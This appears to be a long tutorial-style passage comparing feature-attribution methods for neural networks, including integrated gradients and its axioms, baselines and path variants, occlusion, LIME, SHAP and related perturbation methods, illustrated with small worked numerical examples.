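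The proof needs some care for ReLU networks, which have kinks where the slope does not exist. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that f is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough, since Cantor's staircase function is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere. They repaired the proof by requiring that the output never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, which holds for ordinary ReLU networks, and that the slopes exist at almost every point on the path.

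The function max(x₁, x₂) violates the second condition on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because its kink runs along the whole line. The scores on either side of the kink are well defined but very different, with IG giving (1, 0) at (1, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that such jumps can occur in any network with ReLUs or maximum functions, and that there is a limit on how fast IG scores can change when a network's gradient changes smoothly.

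IG differs from gradient times input only if the slopes change along the path. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by t multiplies every unit's sum by t, so no unit switches on or off between a zero baseline and the input. IG from (0, 0) to (2, 2) therefore equals gradient times input for the previous section's two-unit network, and both give (13, −8). The network at the start of this section saturates because it has a bias of 1 inside its ReLU.

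### What the axioms rule out

In the saturated example, scores of (1, 0), (5, −4) and (0.5, 0.5) all satisfy completeness, so Sundararajan and colleagues combined it with other axioms.

**Sensitivity** requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The one-input function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at a baseline of 0 to 1 at an input of 2, but its slope at 2 is zero, so the plain gradient and gradient times input both fail. DeconvNet and Guided Backprop also fail, because the signal arriving at the ReLU is −1 and both methods set negative signals to zero. IG passes because it gives zero to features that are the same in the input and the baseline, and so assigns the whole difference in output to the one that changed. A related axiom, often called dummy, requires a score of zero for any feature that the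 function ignores.

**Implementation invariance** requires identical scores for two networks that always produce the same output. This rules out DeepLIFT. For inputs that are never negative, such as pixel intensities, these formulas describe the same function:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − x₂)

At (3, 1) with a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for the version with one ReLU and (2, −1) for the version with two. IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's results differ because it multiplies ratios of changes, which do not generally obey the chain rule as slopes do. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same objection to LRP, but whether it holds depends on the LRP rule. In a ReLU network, ε-LRP equals gradient times input, so it satisfies implementation invariance there but fails sensitivity.

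Implementation invariance, which requires attribution scores to depend only on the function a network computes, is less obviously desirable than sensitivity. Two networks can compute the same function by different steps, and someone studying those steps may want the scores to differ.

**Linearity** requires that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. Saliency maps violate this because they take absolute values. For example, the input x₁ scores 1 for the function x₁ and 1 for −x₁. The sum of these functions is zero everywhere, so x₁ scores 0 for it instead of the 2 that linearity requires.

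**Symmetry** requires two features to get the same score if swapping them never changes the function's output and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. This rules out paths that change one feature before the other. In the saturated example, raising x₁ to 1 and then x₂ gives scores of (1, 0), because the output reaches 1 before x₂ changes.

### Do the axioms single out IG?

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and dummy. A path method accumulates gradients along any path from the baseline to the input. They took the claim from an economic theorem about dividing a project's cost among participants according to their demands. In that setting, extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share, but neither condition holds for neural networks.

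Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not carry over. It covers only monotone paths, on which no feature turns back, and methods that average over such paths. A path that does turn back satisfies the same four axioms and can give odd results. For f = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the straight line gives each feature 0.5. A path that goes round the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), returns to (0, 0), and then follows the straight line gives (−0.5, 1.5). Here x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output anywhere in the square.

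Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. With this axiom, they prove that every method satisfying the full set of axioms is an average over monotone paths for smooth functions. They extend the result to ReLU networks under further conditions.

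Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas constructed a counterexample. Symmetry constrains the path only when two features share both their baseline value and their input value, so their method uses a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others. They admit that the method is artificial and that they see no reason to use it.

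*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closes this loophole with affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units change, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Among methods that use a single monotone path, only IG satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. The paper also proves IG's uniqueness from several other sets of axioms.

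So IG is unique only if we accept more axioms than the original paper listed or rule out averages over several paths. Shapley values are such an average, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that these values also satisfy the original axioms. The dispute over uniqueness matters less in practice than the choice of baseline, which these axioms don't specify.

### How many steps are enough?

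Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at m evenly spaced points and averaging:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

In the saturated example, where the exact scores are 0.5 and 0.5, the approximation gives:

| Steps (m) | Score for each input | Sum of scores | Completeness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.450 | 0.900 | 10% |
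| 100 | 0.490 | 0.980 | 2% |
| 300 | 0.497 | 0.993 | 0.7% |

The position of the points matters as well as their number. Ten points at the midpoints of the steps, instead of at the ends, would have given exactly 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) used 200 for image networks. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, but the steps can run in parallel, as SmoothGrad's noisy copies can.

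Completeness provides a quick check. The user adds up the scores, compares the total with f(x) − f(x′), and increases m if they differ too much. But the check can miss errors that cancel. If one pixel's score is 0.3 too high and another's is 0.3 too low, the total is still right. It is safer to also double m and see whether the individual scores change.

### What the baseline decides

IG scores explain the difference between the network's output at the input and its output at the baseline, so changing the baseline changes the difference being explained. In the two-unit network, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 3) reverses the sign of x₂'s score, as it did for DeepLIFT. IG satisfies every axiom above with either baseline.

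Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is near zero, so that the attribution scores add up to roughly the prediction itself. They say the baseline should also contain no signal. A photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly so that the network's output for "elephant" was zero, but attributions computed from that baseline would partly reflect the microscope and the alteration. For images they suggest a black image, and for text they replace each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) with zeros. No word has an all-zero embedding, but training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so they regard zero as the natural limiting case of an unimportant word.

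With a black baseline, IG gives black pixels no credit, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for them. Gradient times input has the same defect. The function ReLU(1 − x) detects darkness, with an output of 1 for a black pixel (x = 0) and 0 for a white one (x = 1), yet IG scores the black pixel 0 from a black baseline and 1 from a white baseline. A white or grey baseline likewise gives no credit to pixels of its own colour. Users who set the baseline to zero may choose grey by accident, because many image networks rescale pixels so that zero stands for the average colour.

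Several alternatives avoid relying on a single colour:

- Averaging the scores from a black and a white baseline gives every pixel at least one baseline that differs from it.
- A random baseline differs from the input at nearly every pixel, but the scores depend on the draw, so users average over several.
- A blurred copy of the input keeps its rough colours and removes detail. The scores then concern the detail, and a pixel in the middle of a plain area gets almost nothing because blurring hardly changes it.

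Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compare options like these in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) and emphasise that each rests on its own assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, uses real training examples as baselines and averages IG over them. Their objection to black and white images is that such images look nothing like the training data. Software can approximate the average by repeatedly drawing a training example and a random point on the line from it to the input. As Lundstrom and colleagues set out, a version of completeness still holds:

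Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = f(x) − (average of f over the baselines)

The expected gradients scores therefore account for the difference between this input's output and the average output. Suppose the saturated network has only two training examples, (0, 0) and (1, 0). IG at (1, 1) is (0.5, 0.5) from (0, 0), but it is (0, 0) from (1, 0), where the output is already 1. Expected gradients averages these to get (0.25, 0.25), which sums to 0.5, the output of 1 minus the average output of 0.5. This seems sensible if the user wants to know what sets an input apart from typical ones, but the scores then depend on the dataset as well as the network. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

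Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how much the baseline matters on three image tasks. They compared IG's heat maps with regions that people had marked, using a score (the AUC) on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

| Images | Black | Black and white | Two random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (Inception v2) | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| Open Images | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 |
| Retina photographs | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |

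Random baselines did best on ordinary photographs and worst on retinas. Retina photographs usually show a bright disc on a black surround. A black baseline automatically gives the surround no credit, and annotators would give it none either, which may explain the retina result. The comparison suggests that no single default suits every kind of image, but it measures plausibility, so it can't show which baseline gives the most faithful scores.

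*GANMEX*, a paper on baselines for classifiers with many classes, criticizes researchers for typically treating the choice of baseline as an afterthought. I think it is more useful to state the comparison in words before computing anything ("compared with a black image", "compared with a typical harmless file") and to check whether it is the one the reader cares about.

### Changing the path

Even with a suitable baseline, IG's maps of photographs are often noisy. Kapishnikov and colleagues trace some of the noise to the straight-line path. They found that the gradients along it were at least about ten times larger than the slope of the output in the path's direction. Much of the gradient therefore has no effect on the output along the path, but it still enters the scores. If two pixels increase by the same amount and have slopes of 100 and −100, their effects on the output cancel, yet one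 gets a large positive score and the other a large negative one. These scores also cancel in the sum, so checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem. The errors don't average out along the path either, because gradients at different points tend to be correlated.

Their remedy, Guided IG, chooses the path as it goes:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute slopes.
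3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, recording the slope times the movement as part of their scores.
4. Compute the gradient again and repeat until every pixel matches the input.

The method changes pixels with large slopes later, because their slopes may have shrunk by then. The path can pass through images unlike anything in the training data, so a variant returns it to the straight line at fixed points called anchors. Each step depends on the one before, so software cannot run the steps for a single image in parallel.

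Without anchors, Guided IG raised agreement with the annotators from 0.655 to 0.712 on ImageNet with a black baseline, but lowered it from 0.833 to 0.619 on the retina photographs. With 20 anchors, agreement on the retina photographs rose to 0.863. Grad-CAM scored 0.761 on the same ImageNet test, although Kapishnikov and colleagues say Guided IG outperforms related methods in nearly every experiment.

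They also ran a test without annotators, using paths that start at an image, pass through two random points and return to the image. They argued that every pixel's score should be zero on such a path. Guided IG's mean squared error was less than a third of IG's on all three networks. This is weak evidence, because a method that scored every pixel zero on every path would have no error.

Guided IG can also reverse the order of importance. Take f = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x₁ − x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The slope for x₁ is initially twice the slope for x₂, and IG gives (2/3, 1/3). Guided IG moves x₂ first because its slope is smaller. The output has saturated by the time x₂ reaches 1, so the scores are (0, 1). Guided IG also violates linearity. Adding 10x₂ to the function makes x₁ move first and changes the scores to (1, 10), but linearity requires (0, 11), the sum of the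 scores for f and 10x₂.

Blur IG addresses the choice of baseline instead. Its path starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so the path doesn't introduce a colour from outside the picture. Kapishnikov and colleagues describe the method as needing no baseline, although the blurred copy effectively serves as one. Blur IG scored 0.662 on the ImageNet test, about the same as IG with a black baseline.

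*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes Geodesic IG, which replaces the straight line with a geodesic, the shortest route between two points on a curved surface whose shape depends on the network. The paper argues that these paths preserve symmetry for the networks the method explains. This is compatible with the uniqueness results for IG, because those require one path to work for every possible function, while Geodesic IG, like Guided IG, adapts its path to each network.

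## How do LIME, SHAP and occlusion explain a network without looking inside it?

Integrated gradients compares an input with a baseline using the gradient at many points between them. A model-agnostic explainer makes a similar comparison using only the model's outputs.

Suppose software has divided a photograph into three superpixels, A, B and C, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels that it treats as single features. It hides a superpixel by painting it grey. The network's probability for some class then depends on which superpixels are visible:

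| Visible | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.6 |
| B only | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.9 |

Showing or hiding C doesn't change the output. The output is 0.1 when A and B are both hidden. Showing A adds 0.5, showing B adds 0.1, and showing both adds a further 0.2 on top of those amounts. The methods below differ mainly in how much of that extra 0.2 they attribute to A and to B.

### Occlusion

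Occlusion hides one part of the input at a time and records how far the output falls. Hiding A in the full photograph lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2, and hiding B lowers it to 0.6. The scores for A, B and C are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. They sum to 1.0, although the output for the full photograph is only 0.8 higher than for the grey one. Hiding either A or B removes all of the shared 0.2, so occlusion counts it twice.

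Occlusion can also give inputs too little credit. In the saturated network of the previous section, removing either input left the output at 1, so occlusion would score both zero.

Zeiler and Fergus used a sliding grey square, instead of superpixels, to test whether their network recognised the object itself or relied on its surroundings. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes how the square moves across the photograph in fixed steps. The probability of the correct class at each position forms a heat map. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made "tennis ball" the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside the network therefore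 doesn't prove that the output depends on it.

The user chooses the size of the square and how far it moves at each step. A 32-pixel square that moves 8 pixels at a time across a 224 × 224 image needs 625 queries. A smaller square gives a finer map, but may leave enough of the object visible for the network to recognise.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure, which works on photographs as follows:

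1. Divide the photograph into superpixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of superpixels painted grey, and query the network on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that depends on its distance D from the original: π = exp(−D²/σ²). The user sets the width σ.
4. Select K superpixels with the Lasso, a type of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.
5. Fit a linear model to those K superpixels by weighted least squares. Its coefficients are the scores.

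The example has only eight possible copies, so we can use each one once. If they all have equal weight, the coefficient for A is the average output with A visible minus the average output with A hidden, which is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.6. The coefficient for B is 0.55 − 0.35 = 0.2, and the coefficient for C is 0. A linear model cannot represent the extra 0.2 that A and B produce together, so it misses all eight outputs by 0.05. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend measuring this error and showing it to the user, because a poor fit means the scores describe the network badly.

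The proximity weights change the scores. If each hidden superpixel halves a copy's weight, the fit gives scores of about 0.63, 0.23 and 0. As σ shrinks, copies with few hidden superpixels dominate the fit, and the scores approach occlusion's 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

There is no obviously correct σ. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, point out that with a very large σ the linear model has to fit the network everywhere at once, which fails if the network is complicated. With a very small σ, only copies almost identical to the original count, so the regression has nothing to compare. They analysed a version of LIME for tables of numbers and proved that, when the explained model is linear, LIME's average scores are proportional to that model's slopes, but they also showed that changing one parameter can make an important feature disappear from the explanation. Piaggesi, Guidotti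 and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, say that methods that fit a simple model around one input are generally sensitive to parameters and computationally expensive.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to Inception's prediction that an acoustic guitar was an electric one. The highlighted superpixels included the fretboard, which they considered a natural reason for the mistake. That judgment is about how plausible the explanation seems. The explanation took around 10 minutes to produce.

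### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payment among players who earned it together. Here the superpixels are the players and the change in output is the payment. We start with the grey image, reveal the superpixels one by one, and record how much the output changes at each step. A superpixel's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all orders. A adds 0.5 when it comes before B and 0.7 when it comes after. Each happens in half of the six orders, so A's value is 0.6. B adds 0.1 when it comes before A and 0.3 when it comes after, so its value is 0.2, and C's is 0. The extra 0.2 that appears only when A and B are both visible is split equally between them.

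For M features, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For A, this fraction is 1/3 for the empty set and {B, C}, and 1/6 for {B} and {C}.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed Shapley values as a common standard for explainers and called them SHAP values. They proved that no other scores in a linear explanation satisfy three conditions together:

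- **Local accuracy:** this is completeness, with the fully hidden input as the baseline.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the original input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever else is visible, its score must not fall.

The equally weighted linear fit matched the Shapley values in the example only because no more than two superpixels interact. If the output were 1 when all three superpixels were visible and 0 otherwise, each Shapley value would be 1/3, but the equally weighted fit would give each superpixel 1/4, leaving a quarter of the output unexplained.

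KernelSHAP keeps LIME's regression but chooses the weights so that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. If a copy has s of its M superpixels visible, its weight is:

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s superpixels out of M. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, so the linear model must match the network's output exactly on the grey image (0.1) and on the original (0.9). With three superpixels, the other six copies each have a weight of 1/3. The coefficients that come closest to their outputs while keeping the two exact matches are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.

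With 50 superpixels, KernelSHAP gives the copies that show exactly one superpixel about 13 times as much total weight as the copies that show 25. It also gives a nearly empty copy as much weight as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME would give the nearly empty copy almost no weight. So the two methods can give different scores even when they use the same altered copies.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit in the same way. In one story, a patient's sickness score was 5 with either a fever or a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, each symptom's Shapley value is 1, the average of +5 and −3. Occlusion would give each symptom −3, because removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. Participants' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods tested. But they knew the complete rule, so the study tested whether people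 find Shapley's division sensible and didn't test whether KernelSHAP can recover it from a large network.

### RISE and Anchors

RISE draws a coarse random grid of visible and hidden cells, enlarges it to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount, and runs the network on what remains visible. After many such masks, a pixel's score is roughly the average output when that pixel was visible, according to *Explaining by Removing* (2020). The cell boundaries move from mask to mask, so RISE doesn't need superpixels, but the user still chooses how coarse the grid is. If each superpixel in the example is visible half the time, RISE gives 0.75, 0.55 and 0.45. C's 0.45 is just the average output, so the scores rank the superpixels but are not shares of the prediction. *RISE* (2018) reports that in its own tests the method beat existing ones on automatic measures but was only competitive on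 a pointing test designed around human judgement.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a rule instead of a list of scores. The rule is a condition that is enough to keep the prediction the same, with high probability, when the rest of the input changes. If the example network predicts the class whenever its output exceeds 0.5, "A is visible" is such a condition because the output is then 0.6 or 0.9, but "B is visible" is not, because B alone gives only 0.2. Unlike LIME's scores, the rule specifies where it applies, but it omits B's contribution. Checking a rule takes many queries when there are many features, and the Alan Turing Institute warns that the search may find no rule if the user demands too much precision.

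### Grouping the pixels

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so hiding them one at a time is slow as well as uninformative. A linear regression also needs at least as many copies as features to determine every score, unless it assumes that most scores are zero. Lundberg and Lee did explain single pixels, but in tiny images of handwritten digits and with 50,000 samples per explanation.

Grouping reduces the number of combinations, but there are still too many to try them all. With 50 superpixels, there are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, and testing every one would take roughly 36,000 years at 1,000 queries a second. LIME and KernelSHAP therefore query the network on a random sample of combinations.

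Grouping mainly makes the explanation easier to read, because a person can easily take in ten highlighted patches. But a person or a segmentation algorithm has to decide where the patches begin and end, and the scores depend on that decision. Merging A and C in the example would produce a patch with a score of 0.6, and a heat map would highlight pixels that have no effect. Merging A and B would produce a patch with a score of 0.8 and hide that A matters three times as much as B. Splitting A can be just as misleading. If either half is enough for the network to recognise A, occlusion scores both halves zero, even though hiding them together lowers the output by 0.7.

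Some reasons for a prediction don't correspond to any patch of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint covers the whole picture, so a list of superpixels can't describe it.

Bhattacharya, Poorjam and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach*, call segment-level explanations imprecise and try to recover detail within each segment. Their method, DAX, scores every pixel by training one small network to imitate the model near the input and another to mask everything except the important pixels. However, DAX queries the model only on copies of the input with whole segments hidden, so it has no data on how the model responds when only part of a segment is hidden. Differences between pixel scores within a segment therefore come from the small networks and may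 not reflect the model.

Text and code raise the same grouping problem. LIME for text treats each distinct word in a document as one feature, so every occurrence of "not" gets the same score. An Android application with half a million instructions is harder to group. Treating each distinct opcode as a word would give at most 218 features, but it would discard the order of the instructions, which the network learned to use. Cutting the sequence into 50 blocks would preserve some of the order, but each block would contain 10,000 instructions, too many for an analyst to read.

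### Inputs that the network has never seen

A photograph with grey patches is unlike the training data, so the network may react to the patches. Suppose a classifier mistakes large grey areas for elephant skin. Hiding a piece of sky would then raise the output for "elephant", and the sky would get a negative score, even if it had no effect on the output for the original photograph. LIME is especially prone to this problem because it hides about half the superpixels in an average copy, whereas occlusion with a small sliding square leaves most of the picture intact.

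Grey is only one possible replacement. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* describes a variant of occlusion that fills the square with random pixel values. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as replacing a superpixel with the average of its neighbours. Choosing a replacement amounts to setting a baseline, with the same consequences as in integrated gradients.

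KernelSHAP can fill hidden features with values from a background dataset of other training examples and average the outputs. Each value is realistic, but the combination may not be. For example, a patch of someone's face might replace a car's wheel. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) note in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* that drawing missing values independently makes sense only if the features are uncorrelated. They were discussing tables of medical data, where high cholesterol and a high body mass index tend to occur together, but the warning also applies to images because neighbouring patches of a photograph are correlated.

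Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by averaging only over hidden values that fit the visible ones, which in principle avoids these combinations. KernelSHAP drops that requirement to keep the calculation manageable. Meeting it for photographs would take a second model that could fill in the hidden parts convincingly, and it would change what the scores mean. If the second model can redraw the hidden half of a wheel from the visible half, hiding it changes the network's output very little, even if the network relied on the hidden half.

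### Different answers on each run

LIME and KernelSHAP scores can change between runs because they depend on which copies the software draws at random, whereas a gradient is the same every time we compute it. For example, if we ignore C and one run queries the network with nothing visible, with only A and with only B, a linear model fits those three outputs exactly with scores of 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B. For the same photograph and network, another run that draws only A, only B and both together gives 0.7 and 0.3.

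More samples reduce the disagreement, but slowly. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg's bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because distant copies get little weight. This weighting may help, but the scores still depend on which samples are drawn. Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeatable, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

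Lundberg and Lee repeated each estimate 200 times on two decision trees, one with 10 input features and one that used only 3 of its 100 input features. For the same number of queries, KernelSHAP estimated the Shapley values more accurately than the older method, which samples feature orders directly. LIME's scores could differ substantially from the Shapley values, and extra samples cannot remove a difference caused by how LIME weights them. The experiment used small models with separate, named features, so it gives little indication of how many samples a photograph needs.

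### Latent SHAP

Even perfect scores for superpixels might not give people the explanation they want. In *Latent SHAP*, Bitton, Malach and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that judges from a photograph whether a celebrity is attractive. Highlighting the mouth doesn't show whether the smile, the lipstick or the shape of the lips influenced the judgement. Bitton and colleagues would prefer scores for features such as "smiling" and "wearing earrings".

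The difficulty is that the network accepts only pixels. To find out how much smiling matters, we would need the same face without the smile. *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data* (2020) changes high-level features and converts the result back into an input for the model. That requires a reliable way to turn a description into a picture. Latent SHAP needs only the opposite conversion, from a picture to a description, which an ordinary classifier can provide. It works like this:

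1. Splice pixels from the photograph into other training images and query the network on each composite.
2. Use the second classifier to describe every composite in terms of the human features, and store the description with the network's output.
3. Form the descriptions that KernelSHAP would need, such as this person's features with "smiling" replaced by its value from another image.
4. Estimate the output for each description by averaging the stored outputs, giving more weight to composites with similar descriptions.
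5. Fit the KernelSHAP regression to these estimates.

The network never processes a version of the face without the smile, so the method estimates the network's output for that description from similar composites. If smiling faces in the data also tend to have high cheekbones, it may be hard to tell which feature affected the network. The composites are also strange images, and two networks now have to process them.

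Bitton and colleagues first tested the method on a simple classifier with eight numerical inputs, where they could also convert the human features back and run ordinary KernelSHAP for comparison. With 200 background examples, the average cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.93, where 1 means the scores are in the same proportions. Adding a little noise to the conversion lowered it to between 0.78 and 0.9. That is a good result, but a nearly linear problem with eight inputs is much simpler than classifying a photograph.

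No such check was possible for the celebrity photographs. The second classifier recognised 39 features, such as a hat or a pointy nose, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100%) of 82.7%, so some descriptions were wrong. The features' scores also depended on the size of the background dataset. For one face, "high cheekbones" had the seventh-largest score with 50 background images but fell out of the top nine with 150. Bitton and colleagues found that the scores broadly matched the correlations between each feature and the attractiveness labels. But a faithful explanation could differ from those correlations, because the network may have learned something else. If it relied on the lighting, none of the 39 features would show that directly, and a correlated feature such as heavy makeup might receive a high score instead.

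*Toward Practical Human-Interpretable Explanations* (Malach, Meiseles and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to language and cybersecurity. Malware analysts could benefit considerably, since "contacts an unknown server" is easier to act on than a score for a block of 10,000 instructions. But someone must first list the human-interpretable features and build a program to detect them, which brings back much of the effort that using raw input was supposed to avoid.

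## Do gradient-based and model-agnostic methods measure the same thing?

On a linear model, most of the methods give identical scores. The final capital from the two investments is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000. With a zero baseline, gradient times input and IG credit $105,000 to x₁ and $10,000 to x₂. So do Shapley values, occlusion and an equally weighted linear fit (LIME without its proximity weights). The slopes are constant, so each investment contributes the same amount whether the money is added gradually or all at once, and whichever investment is added first.

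The plain gradient and SmoothGrad instead give (1.05, 10), which ranks the investments in the opposite order. IG, a gradient-based method, agrees with the model-agnostic KernelSHAP and not with the plain gradient, even though IG needs the network's weights and KernelSHAP doesn't.

### One function, several answers

The methods differ further on the function f = x₁ · x₂². Its output is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at a baseline of (0, 0).

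The slope of x₁x₂² with respect to x₁ is x₂², which is 1 at the input (1, 1), and the slope with respect to x₂ is 2x₁x₂, which is 2. IG averages these slopes along the line of points (t, t) for t from 0 to 1. The slopes there are t² and 2t², and their averages are 1/3 and 2/3. Shapley values use only the outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The feature added second gets all the credit, and each feature is second in half of the orderings, so each gets 1/2.

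| Method | Scores | Sum | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | (1, 2) | 3 | one input, very slightly |
| IG | (1/3, 2/3) | 1 | both inputs together, gradually |
| Shapley values, equally weighted linear fit | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | inputs switched on and off in every combination |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | 2 | one input switched off while the other stays on |

All of these results are calculated correctly. Someone who can adjust the inputs slightly needs the gradient, because a 1% rise in x₂ raises the output by about 2%, while a 1% rise in x₁ raises it by only 1%. Shapley values are unaffected by the square because they use x₂ only at 0 and 1, and squaring changes neither number. They would be the same for x₁ · x₂⁹, for which IG gives (0.1, 0.9).

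Integrated gradients (IG) uses the network's gradients at points between a baseline and the input, which matters more for some inputs than others. A pixel can be half as bright, so values between 0 and 1 are meaningful for images. An Android application either requests a permission or doesn't, so IG would be using gradients at values that no real application can have.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, showed that the two methods agree on sums of smooth one-feature functions and on products of distinct features, such as x₁x₂x₃. They can differ when a product contains a power, and on max(x₁, x₂), which arises in ReLU networks. At (1, 0.99), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit for the maximum to x₁, while Baseline Shapley gives 0.505 to x₁ and 0.495 to x₂. Feng and colleagues judged the differences "not excessively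 big" in ReLU networks they trained on simulated data, but those networks had only five or eight inputs.

### IG as a Shapley value

IG is itself a kind of Shapley value, with smaller players. Suppose we cut x₁ and x₂ into k equal slices each, treat every slice as a separate player, compute the Shapley values and add up the slices of each feature. For x₁ · x₂², the share of x₁ is (2k + 1)/(6k):

| Slices per feature | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
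|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.650 |
| 100 | 0.335 | 0.665 |

As the slices get thinner, the shares approach 1/3 and 2/3, which are the IG scores. Economists call this limit the Aumann–Shapley value and use it to share costs among quantities that can vary continuously. Sarpong and Commey point out that its formula for a smooth function is the same as IG's. IG therefore divides credit by the same principle as the Shapley value, but adds features in tiny increments instead of whole.

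### When LIME gives the same answer as a gradient

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved a direct link between the families. They defined a continuous version of LIME, C-LIME, which adds normally distributed noise to every input, queries the network on the noisy copies and fits an ordinary linear regression. On average, its coefficients equal SmoothGrad's scores for the same noise. Both are

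scoreᵢ = Cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

where a is a noisy copy of the input and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities vary together. The reason is that the slope of a regression through a normally distributed cloud of points equals the function's average slope over that cloud. For x₁ · x₂² at (1, 1), both methods give (1 + σ², 2). The features tie when σ is 1, although the plain gradient gives x₂ twice the score of x₁.

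The result doesn't extend to ordinary LIME, which hides parts of the input instead of adding noise. For tabular data, LIME sorts each feature's values into bins and records only whether a perturbed copy of the input falls in the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that LIME's scores for a linear model are then the model's slopes multiplied by constants that can differ between features, so LIME can rank the features differently than the gradient does.

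Agarwal and colleagues tested the link between C-LIME and SmoothGrad on small networks with 2, 11 and 15 inputs, and found that the two agreed closely with about 100 noisy copies. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so an ordinary regression would need at least that many queries, whereas SmoothGrad's maps changed little beyond 50 gradients. For inputs this large, estimating the same quantity takes far less computation with access to the weights.

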